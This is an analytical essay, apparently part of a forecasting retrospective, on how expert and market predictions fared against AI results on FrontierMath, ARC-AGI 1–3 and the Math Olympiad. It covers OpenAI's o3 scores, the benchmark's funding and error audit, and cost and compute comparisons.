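Tao and the Fields medallist Richard Borcherds also discussed a harder task, mathematical research, in interviews with Epoch AI. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do this unassisted within three to four years. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years, but stressed how uncertain he was. No FrontierMath score could have refuted either forecast, because the benchmark provides the questions and requires only answers, whereas researchers must choose their questions and prove their results.

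Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI, forecast the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025. His median was 25%, more than twelve times the best score at launch, and his 80% range was 14% to 60%.

The o1 results had also suggested that further gains were possible, since scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. But those trends came from easier tests such as the AIME, so they couldn't show how much of FrontierMath a better model would solve.

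### The announcement

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, presented the result on a livestream. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, he said that every model then available scored below 2%, and that o3 could exceed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Another OpenAI employee acknowledged that o3 was the most expensive model ever at test time.

OpenAI's chart showed two scores for o3-preview, a dark bar at about 7% and a light one at 25.2%, without explaining the difference. *o3* took the dark bar to be the score with one attempt per problem, which would make it the fairer comparison with the earlier 2%. The light bar might have come from submitting the most common of many answers, as OpenAI had done with o1 on the AIME. *o3* later ruled out a more generous method, in which a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right.

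Submitting the most common answer from many attempts can help a great deal. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a problem in 20% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 5%. One attempt will usually fail, but after a few hundred attempts the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. FrontierMath suits this method unusually well because the large numbers that make its answers hard to guess also make it unlikely that two mistaken attempts will agree.

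The result surprised people who knew the benchmark or followed AI closely. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called it "far better than our team expected so soon after release". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected such a score to take more than a year. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was also shocked. According to a summary of his blog post on SegmentFault, he had expected the problems to stay out of reach for a while. He also noted that outsiders were confused about how hard the secret problems were.

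These three described their expectations only after they knew the result, and none gave a probability. Besiroglu's forecast allows a more exact comparison. The score was close to his median for the end of 2025, so by that measure it came a year early, and it was well inside his range for that date. Since the best score on a benchmark can only rise, the announcement ruled out every outcome below 25.2% for the end of 2025. He had given those outcomes a total probability of about one half, so the news carried about one bit of surprise for his forecast. The timing must have been more surprising, but he had given no probability for December 2024, so nobody can calculate by how much.

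### OpenAI's funding and access

On the day of the announcement, the public also learned that OpenAI had supported the creation of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

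Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but at first did not disclose who owned the problems or could see them. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work, but many of them didn't know. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their problems, according to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for openness from the start.

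OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train its models on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to the agreement, access to the problems could have helped indirectly. A developer that can score its own models on a benchmark can try several training methods or test-time settings and keep the one that does best. The final score is then somewhat inflated, even though no model has seen an answer. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the withheld problems.

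The two bars on OpenAI's chart are some evidence against simple memorisation. A model can reproduce a remembered answer with little computation, whereas o3-preview apparently needed far more computation to get from 7% to 25%. A later model's results are further evidence against memorisation. OpenAI later commissioned a set of even harder problems, Tier 4, and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 that Epoch AI used for testing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48, including five of the 20 withheld from the company. If access had made no difference, about 3.3 of the eight should have come from the withheld set. GPT-5 Pro therefore did slightly better on the withheld problems, though eight is a small sample and weak evidence about a different model a year earlier. Access probably explains little of o3-preview's score, but without an independent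 test of that model, a modest advantage remains possible.

### Why released o3 scored about 10%

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own results, in which the released model solved about 10% of the problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored higher, between 15% and 19%. Epoch's test of o3 differed from the earlier one, which gave 25%, in the model, the amount of computation and the set of problems. Some coverage nevertheless treated the gap between the two o3 scores as a sign that OpenAI had exaggerated.

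The difference in problem sets is the easiest of these to assess. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI had used a version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later one with 290. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set included all 180, and the released o3 solved the same 45 but none of the other 110, it would still have scored 15.5%. The new problems could have lowered the score, but they are unlikely to account for the whole fall. Chance isn't a good explanation either, because the gap between 25% and 10% is about four times its standard error with samples of this size.

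The models also differed. OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for chat and product use, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains, and this gave it different strengths from o3-preview. ARC Prize had tested both models on its ARC-AGI puzzles. However, the tuning can't explain why o3-preview itself had two such different scores in December. Its lower score, about 7%, was already close to Epoch AI's figure for the released o3.

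That leaves computation as the most likely main cause. The smaller o3-mini shows the same pattern. OpenAI reported that it solved 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use Python, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Glazer said that each model's announcement contained one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. He didn't know exactly how OpenAI had obtained the higher scores, and suggested extreme amounts of computation, tools, supporting software, majority voting or some combination. He was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that level of performance from the model.

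Epoch AI's own test, however, probably understated what the released version of o3 could do. The test, run in April 2025, let the model read and write at most 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) while working on a problem. Epoch AI raised that limit to a million in November 2025 because newer models kept reaching it.

So both scores can be accurate. The 25.2% score is the right comparison for a forecast of what OpenAI could achieve in-house at great expense, and the 10% score is right for a forecast of what a customer could buy. The choice affects how surprising the result was under Besiroglu's forecast. If the two tails of his range were equal, he had given a 10% chance that the best score at the end of 2025 would be below 14%. A score of 10% in April eliminated only part of that tail, which amounts to less than 0.15 bits of surprise. Publicly available models then reached his median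 roughly on time. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 38% on the same version of the benchmark.

### Whether short answers show mathematical ability

The day after OpenAI's announcement, an employee of the European AI Office, a former Olympiad silver medallist who was alarmed by the result, asked Glazer what he made of it. Glazer said he was shocked too and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and win an easy gold. A few months later, the employee wrote *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* to explain why he thought they had both overreacted.

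He had been trying o3-mini at its highest public setting, and to his knowledge it couldn't solve a single recent Olympiad problem. He also gave it problems from a Hungarian monthly competition for school students. One was to determine whether a grasshopper can visit every positive whole number exactly once while making a jump of every length exactly once. The model never solved it and kept giving the wrong final answer, although four Hungarian ninth-graders and one eighth-grader had solved it in December. Overall, he thought o3-mini was about as good as the best eighth-grader in Hungary. Yet according to OpenAI, the same model had solved 32% of the problems on FrontierMath.

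He blamed the form of the questions. FrontierMath problems must have answers that software can check, and he had found, while choosing problems for contests, that it is surprisingly hard to write creative problems whose answer is a number. In contests with numerical answers, such as the AIME, an experienced contestant usually sees the main idea at once, and the hard part is calculating quickly and correctly. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems had turned out to be similar for AI models, despite the problem writers' efforts.

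The mathematician Daniel Litt, who contributed to FrontierMath, pointed out that language models sometimes get hard numerical questions right because guessing an answer can be much easier than proving it. Buzzard repeated this point in a Lean community discussion in April 2025. He had found the models' written answers to the Putnam competition for undergraduates "abysmal".

The easiest of Epoch AI's public problems illustrates Litt's point. It asks how many points lie on the curve *x*³*y* + *y*³*z* + *z*³*x* = 0 in a finite number system with 5¹⁸ elements. A computer can count the points in the smaller systems with 5, 25 and 125 elements, and finds 6, 26 and 126. These counts suggest the formula 5ⁿ + 1, but the true count at *n* = 18 is larger by 6 × 5⁹, or 11,718,750, so a crude guess fails, as Epoch AI intended.

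A solver can make a better guess by using the well-known theorem that the count always equals 5ⁿ + 1 minus the sum of the *n*th powers of six fixed numbers. The solver can look for six numbers that fit the three known counts, find a neat set, and put *n* = 18 into the formula. A proof must also show that no other six numbers fit. Epoch AI's solution includes this step, but a model that skips it gets full credit, whereas the same answer would lose marks in a proof contest.

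Glazer replied to the essay with evidence from the high-scoring run of o3-mini, whose extremely long chains of thought he had been able to read. The model generated objections to its own reasoning, corrected many of its mistakes and backtracked until it reached a solution with high confidence. The essay's author had seen o3-mini repeat itself without making progress, and had doubted that more time would help. He called Glazer's evidence an interesting update and added it to his essay. He still wanted OpenAI to report results on the Olympiad or a similar contest, where outsiders can judge the problems for themselves.

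Glazer's reply answers the claim that the high scores came mostly from guesswork, since a model that only guessed would be unlikely to look for its own errors. It also means that the essay's experiments are weak evidence about the configuration behind the 25% score, which nobody outside OpenAI could try. But it doesn't show that the model could write proofs, which FrontierMath didn't test. Glazer said that even the public version's performance was nowhere near good enough to crush Olympiad problems, and he planned to revise his forecast. The OpenAI model that reached Olympiad gold level seven months after the announcement was a different one.

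OpenAI's results for o3-mini make it less likely that o3-preview simply solved the easiest quarter of the benchmark. Some readers had supposed this because Tier 1 made up 25% of the problems and the model had scored 25%. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of Tier 3, the hardest tier, and 32% of the whole set. But when Epoch AI tested o3-mini at a lower setting, the model did much better on Tier 1 than on the other two tiers. If OpenAI's figure is right, its model solved over a quarter of the hardest tier within months of Tao's prediction that such problems would be beyond AI for years. The problems it solved may have been different from the ones Tao saw, or may have had shortcuts. One contributor commented that the problems varied greatly in how easy they were to guess, and that Litt, by his own account, hadn't fully taken in the requirement to prevent guessing.

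People don't score anywhere near 100% either. Epoch AI held a competition in which eight teams tried a selection of the problems, and its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts human performance at roughly 20–30%. Between them, the eight teams solved about 35% of the selection. These figures aren't directly comparable with o3-preview's because the selection had a different mix of tiers from the full benchmark, but they show why a score of 25% shouldn't be read as a quarter of a mathematician's ability. The problems cover so many fields that even a team of strong mathematicians lacks the background for most of them, whereas a language model's training covers every field to some extent.

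### The audit of 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It then checked the problems by hand and found more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version, released on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) and left 338 in the benchmark.

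The error rate was more than eight times the 1 in 20 that Epoch AI had estimated at the launch. Hard problems are difficult to check, and few people could check these because they were secret. Even the public examples had received little scrutiny. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that a definition in the first example made no sense as written. The flaw had taken five minutes to find, but the problem had been online for four months and apparently nobody had reported it.

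An error in a problem or its grader can cause a correct solution to be rejected. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of another public problem. Several models had been solving the problem as written, but the stored answer was for the problem its author had meant to write. In a Tier 4 problem, the error was in the grader rather than the question. After fixing it, Epoch AI gave credit to five versions of OpenAI's models that had answered correctly.

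The matrix problem described earlier has a flaw of this kind in its published wording. Its rule for which pairs commute depends on which matrix is named first. The pair (1, 2) must satisfy (AᵢAⱼ)³ = I, but the pair (2, 1), which is the same two matrices, must commute. Taken literally, the conditions require all the pairs to commute and three of them to satisfy the cube condition as well, which is possible only if all four matrices are equal. The answer is then the number of matrices that are their own inverses, which is 1,001. A solver who followed the text exactly would give that answer and get no credit, while one who recognized the author's intention would answer 625,243,878,951.

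A calculation shows how much such errors could have lowered o3-preview's score. Suppose that errors in a fraction *f* of the problems cause every correct solution to be marked wrong, that the model solves sound and faulty problems at the same rate, and that it never gets credit for a wrong answer. The fraction of all the problems it correctly solves is then its published score divided by 1 − *f*. If *f* were 42%, only about 104 of the 180 problems in OpenAI's test could have earned the model credit. Its 45 or so credited answers would all have come from those 104, for a success rate of about 43%.

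| Share of problems that reject correct solutions | o3-preview (published score 25.2%) | Released o3 (published score 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 10.0% |
| 21% (half of the faulty problems) | 31.9% | 12.7% |
| 42% (all of the faulty problems) | 43.4% | 17.2% |

The bottom row is probably too high. A model can often work out the intended meaning of a badly worded problem and match the stored answer. The person who wrote the problem with the meaningless definition had heard that models were reaching approximately correct answers to it. The correction would also be smaller if most of the errors were in hard problems that o3-preview couldn't have solved anyway. The 180 problems of December 2024 may also have had a different error rate from the full set.

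When Epoch AI tested models on version 2, scores rose across the board and the rankings were similar, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If o3-preview behaved like the retested models, it was better at these problems than its published score suggested, though how much better is less clear. The models that had scored below 2% would also have been better than their scores suggested. But even if correct solutions to every faulty problem had been marked wrong, their true success rate would have been below 3.5%, and o3-preview's improvement over them would have been about as large as the published scores indicated.

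### How much of the surprise survives

Epoch AI's team and Shlegeris were surprised that any system could reach 25% so soon, and the checks give them little reason to revise that reaction. The computation OpenAI used can explain why the released o3 scored lower. Errors in the benchmark probably lowered the original 25.2% score, and OpenAI's access to the problems seems unlikely to have raised it by much. The main weakness is that nobody else tested o3-preview on FrontierMath with the same settings, so the 25.2% still depends on OpenAI's own report.

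The conclusions people drew about mathematics in general hold up less well. A quarter of the problems were no harder than Olympiad or undergraduate questions, and none of the problems required a proof. Glazer knew this better than almost anyone, but he still wrongly inferred from the score that o3 would easily win Olympiad gold.

OpenAI ran the reported test on a version of FrontierMath dated 26 November 2024, so it knew the result for at most 24 days before announcing it. It may have had earlier signs from other versions of the problems or from its own tests. Outsiders could have learned of the result a few weeks sooner if OpenAI had published it at once, but they would have needed information about o3's training to predict it much earlier.

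## o3's ARC-AGI scores of December 2024

ARC-AGI tests abstract reasoning with puzzles on coloured grids. It isn't a mathematics test, but OpenAI announced o3-preview's ARC-AGI scores on the same livestream as its 25.2% on FrontierMath, and they surprised ARC-AGI's creator. They are also easier to trust than the FrontierMath score, because ARC Prize, the outside organisation that runs ARC-AGI, measured them. It tested the model at two levels of computation that OpenAI had chosen.

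### The puzzles and who can see them

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the benchmark in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. He defined intelligence as how efficiently someone acquires new skills. A test of intelligence therefore has to pose problems nobody can prepare for, since otherwise it measures skills the test-taker already has.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually three. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours, and the solver gets two attempts. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, describes a puzzle whose grids contain rectangles and a few single blue squares. The rule is to draw a line between the blue squares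 and turn every rectangle that the line crosses blue. A solver needs to know what a line and an object are, but doesn't need language or factual knowledge. Chollet says that children have this "core knowledge" by the age of four.

The original version of ARC-AGI has 400 public training puzzles, which introduce the basic concepts, and 400 harder public evaluation puzzles. Anyone can download these, so a model may have been trained on the answers. ARC Prize keeps another 100 puzzles semi-private. It doesn't publish them, but it uses them to test commercial models, so AI companies' servers receive the questions. The last 100 are private, and ARC Prize uses them only to test contest programs that run without internet access.

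Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Paid online workers averaged about 85% on the easier training puzzles, and that score became the target for AI.

### What Chollet and Knoop expected

On 11 June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a contest with more than a million dollars in prizes. The first team to reach 85% on the private puzzles would win half a million dollars, provided that its program finished within 12 hours on a modest graphics processor and the team published the program.

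That day the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with them, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel asked why the next year's largest language model wouldn't master the benchmark. Chollet was "pretty skeptical that we're going to see an LLM do 80%" within a year, though he didn't rule it out. Knoop didn't expect anyone to win the main prize that year and said, "My prior is that ARC is going to take years to solve."

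Chollet thought of a language model as a huge store of small programs learned from its training text, from which it retrieves one that fits the problem. He said that models could solve Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter by a fixed number of places, when the shift was three or five, which are common online, but not when it was nine. In his view, a new ARC puzzle requires a program that isn't in the store. Patel suggested that models might just have trouble reading the grids, since they received them as strings of digits. Chollet replied that a model trained on some of the puzzles does well on small variations of them, so reading the grids couldn't be the main obstacle.

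Chollet also described a method and said that "something like this would solve ARC." A computer can find a rule by trying combinations of basic operations until one fits all the examples, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to search. He wanted one neural network to pick out the most promising next step and another to evaluate whether to continue or backtrack.

Patel's friends in the field had a simpler plan, which was to use reinforcement learning to teach a language model to reason. They expected this to happen within a couple of years. Chollet called this kind of deliberate reasoning "the very hard and unobvious part". Three months later OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained much as the friends proposed. We have their forecast only second-hand and without a probability, but it was right about both the method and the timing.

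Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research, tested Chollet's claim with an existing model. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024), he reports that he solved half of a sample of the public evaluation puzzles with six days of work. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short programs per puzzle. Greenblatt's software kept the programs that reproduced the examples and submitted their most common outputs. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score. He concluded that ARC-AGI would be "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale".

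Greenblatt also estimated what three top engineers could achieve if they could retrain GPT-4o and had a year and $10 million of computation. He gave them a 70% chance of beating typical online workers for under $100 per puzzle, and a 35% chance of reaching 85%. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody ran that experiment, so these forecasts can't be checked.

Chollet and Knoop hadn't visibly changed their view by December. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) wrote that ARC-AGI "remains unbeaten" and called it the most important unsolved benchmark in AI. They submitted the report on 5 December, fifteen days before OpenAI's announcement.

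### Public forecasts of the 85% target

Few people had forecast when an AI would reach the target. Only four forecasters answered a Metaculus question that opened in July 2024, *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024). Their median was July 2026, and they gave a 25% chance to a date before late June 2025. Metaculus resolved the question to 20 December 2024, about eighteen months before the median. The forecasters had given a date that early less than a 25% chance, which amounts to more than two bits of surprise. Eleven people answered a second Metaculus question, with a median of July 2025, but it is unclear whether they did so before or after the announcement.

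Traders on Manifold were more optimistic about a harder target. On 16 December 2024, the market *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49%. OpenAI's closed model wasn't eligible for the prize, which nobody claimed in time. Greenblatt had opened another market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, which allowed closed models but limited the cost to roughly $10,000. It resolved to no for 2024 because o3-preview passed 85% only at a far higher cost.

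These terms also matter for judging what Knoop said, because he was talking about a prize for cheap, published programs, which was still unclaimed at the end of 2025. Chollet's doubt was about what the largest language model could do, and o3-preview passed 80% about six months after he expressed it.

### The scores before o3

Knoop posted a list of earlier results on the day of the announcement, and Nathan Lambert (2024) reproduces it in *OpenAI's o3: The grand finale of AI in 2024*. The table adds to that list the best score on ARC Prize's public leaderboard two days before the announcement.

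| System | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 21% |
| o1, high setting (2024) | 32% |
| o1 Pro (2024) | about 50% |
| Jeremy Berman's search method (2024) | 53.6% |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts per puzzle (2024) | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle (2024) | 87.5% |

Berman, a software entrepreneur, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% on its own. His program had the model write candidate solutions in Python, tested them on the examples, and gave the best ones back to the model to vary and improve. It produced up to 500 candidates per puzzle. In *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize also reports 47.5% for a team from MIT and Cornell, which briefly retrained a small model on each puzzle's examples before the model answered. The best contest score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during the year.

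The apparent size of the jump to 75.7% therefore depends on what it is compared with. ARC Prize stressed that language models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%, but the 5% was GPT-4o's score without extended reasoning. Methods that used more computation on each puzzle had already reached about 50%, and o3-preview's cheaper run beat the best of them by 22 points. That is still a big improvement, since Greenblatt had estimated that his own method would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%.

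### What the test measured

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3-preview scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times the computation. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the scores were 82.8% and 91.5%. Because there were only 100 semi-private puzzles, each score on that set has a standard error of three or four percentage points. The 75.7% was clearly a record, but 87.5% is too close to the 85% target to be sure that the model's true success rate was above it.

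ARC Prize now estimates that o3-preview cost $26 per puzzle in the cheaper run and $4,560 in the expensive one. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize multiplies the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model. It has revised the estimates twice. It originally used o1's price of $60 per million tokens and now uses o3-pro's price of $80.

Whether the 75.7% score qualified for the public leaderboard depended on which token price was used. Lambert notes that the leaderboard's rules allowed a total of $10,000 for the semi-private and public evaluation puzzles. The cheaper runs used 144.5 million tokens on the two sets, which cost about $8,700 at the original price and about $11,600 at the current one.

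### Search, or many attempts

Chollet, who wrote the analysis for ARC Prize, called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He had seen OpenAI's earlier models fail for years on puzzles that children can solve, but o3 could adapt to new puzzles. He thought more computation alone could not have brought GPT-4 to the same result. He wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

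Chollet kept his theory, though. He suggested that o3-preview no longer just fetched stored programs but wrote new ones, in the form of chains of thought in ordinary language. He conjectured that the model searched through many possible chains while an evaluator model guided it towards promising ones, perhaps as the game-playing program AlphaZero searches through moves. This was close to the method he had said in June would solve the benchmark. One important difference, he noted, was that a computer can run a Python program on the examples to see whether it works, but a plan in English needs another model to judge it, and that model can be wrong.

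Lambert thought this explanation was needlessly complicated. He saw no evidence of a guided search, and OpenAI employees had described o3 as simply a language model trained with reinforcement learning. The cost had helped lead people to suspect a search, because thousands of dollars per puzzle implied tens of millions of tokens, far more than a model could write in one chain of thought. Lambert pointed out that 1,024 separate attempts would account for that many tokens, and that OpenAI could then have submitted the most common answer.

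ARC Prize's token counts fit his account. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens for 600 attempts, and the larger run used 5.7 billion for 102,400. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The extra computation evidently went into more attempts of the same average length, as one would expect if the attempts were independent. The counts can't rule out an evaluator that chose among finished answers, and OpenAI hasn't said how it combined the answers.

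The number and length of o3's attempts are known, but the search and the evaluator are Chollet's conjecture, as he said himself. In April 2025, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* still described the mechanism as speculative.

Chollet was right that larger models of the old kind wouldn't be enough. But his theory had become hard to test with a benchmark, because if solving new puzzles proves that a system is searching for programs, no score could show that a language model had solved them in some other way. His more specific forecast in June was that the missing ability would require a difficult new architecture, but OpenAI seems to have got it by training a language model to reason and then running it many times.

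### How the result held up

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, about 300. ARC Prize disclosed this at once but had no version without that training to test, so nobody knows how much the training helped. The training puzzles exist to teach the basic concepts, and Chollet had said in June that some training on them was legitimate. He considered it cheating to generate millions of similar puzzles in the hope that some would match the test. Three hundred real puzzles seem modest next to the 400,000 artificial ones the MIT and Cornell team had trained on, but OpenAI didn't say whether it had also created variations of the 300.

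Chollet's own analysis gave a bigger reason for caution. A large combination of low-compute contest entries could already score 81% on the private puzzles. No single entry came close, but different entries solved different puzzles. Specialised methods running on modest hardware could therefore solve much of the benchmark. Those programs could only solve ARC puzzles, however, whereas o3-preview was a general model that also did well at mathematics and coding.

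o3-preview also failed some puzzles that people find easy. Even with 1,024 attempts, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, including the one with the blue squares and the line.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, its scores on the semi-private puzzles were much lower, at 41% on the low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the figure off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be the easiest.

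The fall from 75.7% to 53% has at least three possible causes. OpenAI used a different model, gave it less computation, and told ARC Prize that it hadn't trained this one directly on the puzzles. The published results don't show how much each change mattered. The 53% score was still far above the roughly 30% where ARC Prize found that ordinary reasoning models levelled off. It also roughly equalled Berman's record without his program around the model. In April 2025 a customer could buy an ability that had required a specialist's elaborate search the previous December, though the score was still far below 87.5%.

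Greenblatt had argued in June 2024 that benchmarks should allow expensive attempts, because a task that costs ten times as much to do with AI as with a person will probably become much cheaper for AI within a few years. Later ARC-AGI results support his prediction. By August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small model by that year's standards, had matched the 87.5% score of o3's half-million-dollar run, according to ARC Prize's table of results.

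### Chollet's forecast for ARC-AGI-2

In the December analysis, Chollet also predicted from early tests that o3 could "potentially" score below 30% on the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, however much computation it used, while a smart person would score above 95%. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It kept the grids but used puzzles that combine several rules or give symbols a meaning. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle without training.

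The released o3 scored 2.9% at its medium setting. Chollet's forecast was right, at least for that model, but it wasn't very hard to get right. He had early results to go on, the limit he named was ten times the actual score, and he hedged with "potentially". The forecast also didn't cover how long the new puzzles would stay hard for later models, which would be more useful to know.

The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles didn't stay hard for long. By 5 December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. A program that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and repeatedly checked and revised its answers reached 54%, at $31 per puzzle. The contest entries, which had tight limits on computation, reached only 24%. In July 2025, Manifold traders had given a 17% chance that the prize-winning entry would score at least 50%, in *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?*,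 so their penalty was only 0.27 bits.

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues described the remaining gap in accuracy on both versions as mainly an engineering problem, whereas in 2024 they had said that beating the benchmark would take new ideas. They still thought solving the puzzles efficiently would need new science. They also warned that reasoning models did well only where their training had covered the subject, and that this allowed new kinds of contamination even when the test puzzles stayed secret.

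The accuracy gap closed within the year. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November, just above the level Chollet had expected of a smart person. On the original ARC-AGI, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5%.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its creators' expectations

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, replacing the static puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and must experiment to learn what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, as ARC Prize reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

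In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The result puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the software that connected the model to the games. This software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and in long games it also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

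OpenAI stood to benefit from that conclusion, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at best 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with a version that preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its table lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, apparently with the more favourable software. The early scores near zero were therefore partly a result of the test set-up, and any trend extrapolated from them started too low.

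| Version | Launch | Early score | A listed score above 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3: 0% (2020) | o3-preview: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Released o3: 2.9% (April 2025) | Claude Fable 5: 89.2% (June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-5.5: 0.43% (May 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% (September 2026) |

The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years, the second at most fifteen months and the third less than six months. ARC Prize's creators correctly predicted each time that existing models would struggle with the new version, but they had designed it around what those models couldn't do. They were less accurate about which difficulties would last. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, they expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. Astra, in the configuration with the best memory, used fewer actions than the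 median person on 96% of the levels.

The creators became more careful about what a high score would mean. When they launched ARC-AGI-3, they said that mastering it wouldn't prove that an AI had general intelligence, and in September they reported that their expectation about actions had failed. But they published no probabilities or dates that would show whether their timing had improved. A cruder method, extending the line on a chart, did well. When GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* remarked that this method would put ARC-AGI-3 scores at their ceiling by the end of the year. Scores reached it in about two months with the software that preserved the model's reasoning.

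## What was expected in the year before the 2025 Olympiad

By the summer of 2024 forecasters had an actual system to judge, whereas in 2021 and 2022 they had to guess about systems that nobody had built. On 25 July, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported full marks on four of that year's six problems, a total one point short of gold. Over the next twelve months, the prediction-market price of an AI winning gold in 2025 mostly fell.

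### The silver-level result of July 2024

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Its other program, AlphaProof, solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, but ran for up to three days. It made no progress on the two combinatorics problems.

AlphaProof builds a Lean proof one step at a time. A neural network proposes several next steps and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a search program explores the most promising branches. Hubert and colleagues tested it on past Olympiad problems with different amounts of computation. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips increased the share of problems solved by more than ten percentage points. Training on variants of each problem added another 15 points, but took up to hundreds of chip-days per problem.

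Google DeepMind did not publish these figures until November 2025, so forecasters in 2024 had to guess how easily it could fit three days of work into a session of four and a half hours, a speed-up of at least 16 times. David Silver, who led its work on reinforcement learning, told the New York Times that speed depended only on how much computing power one was prepared to use.

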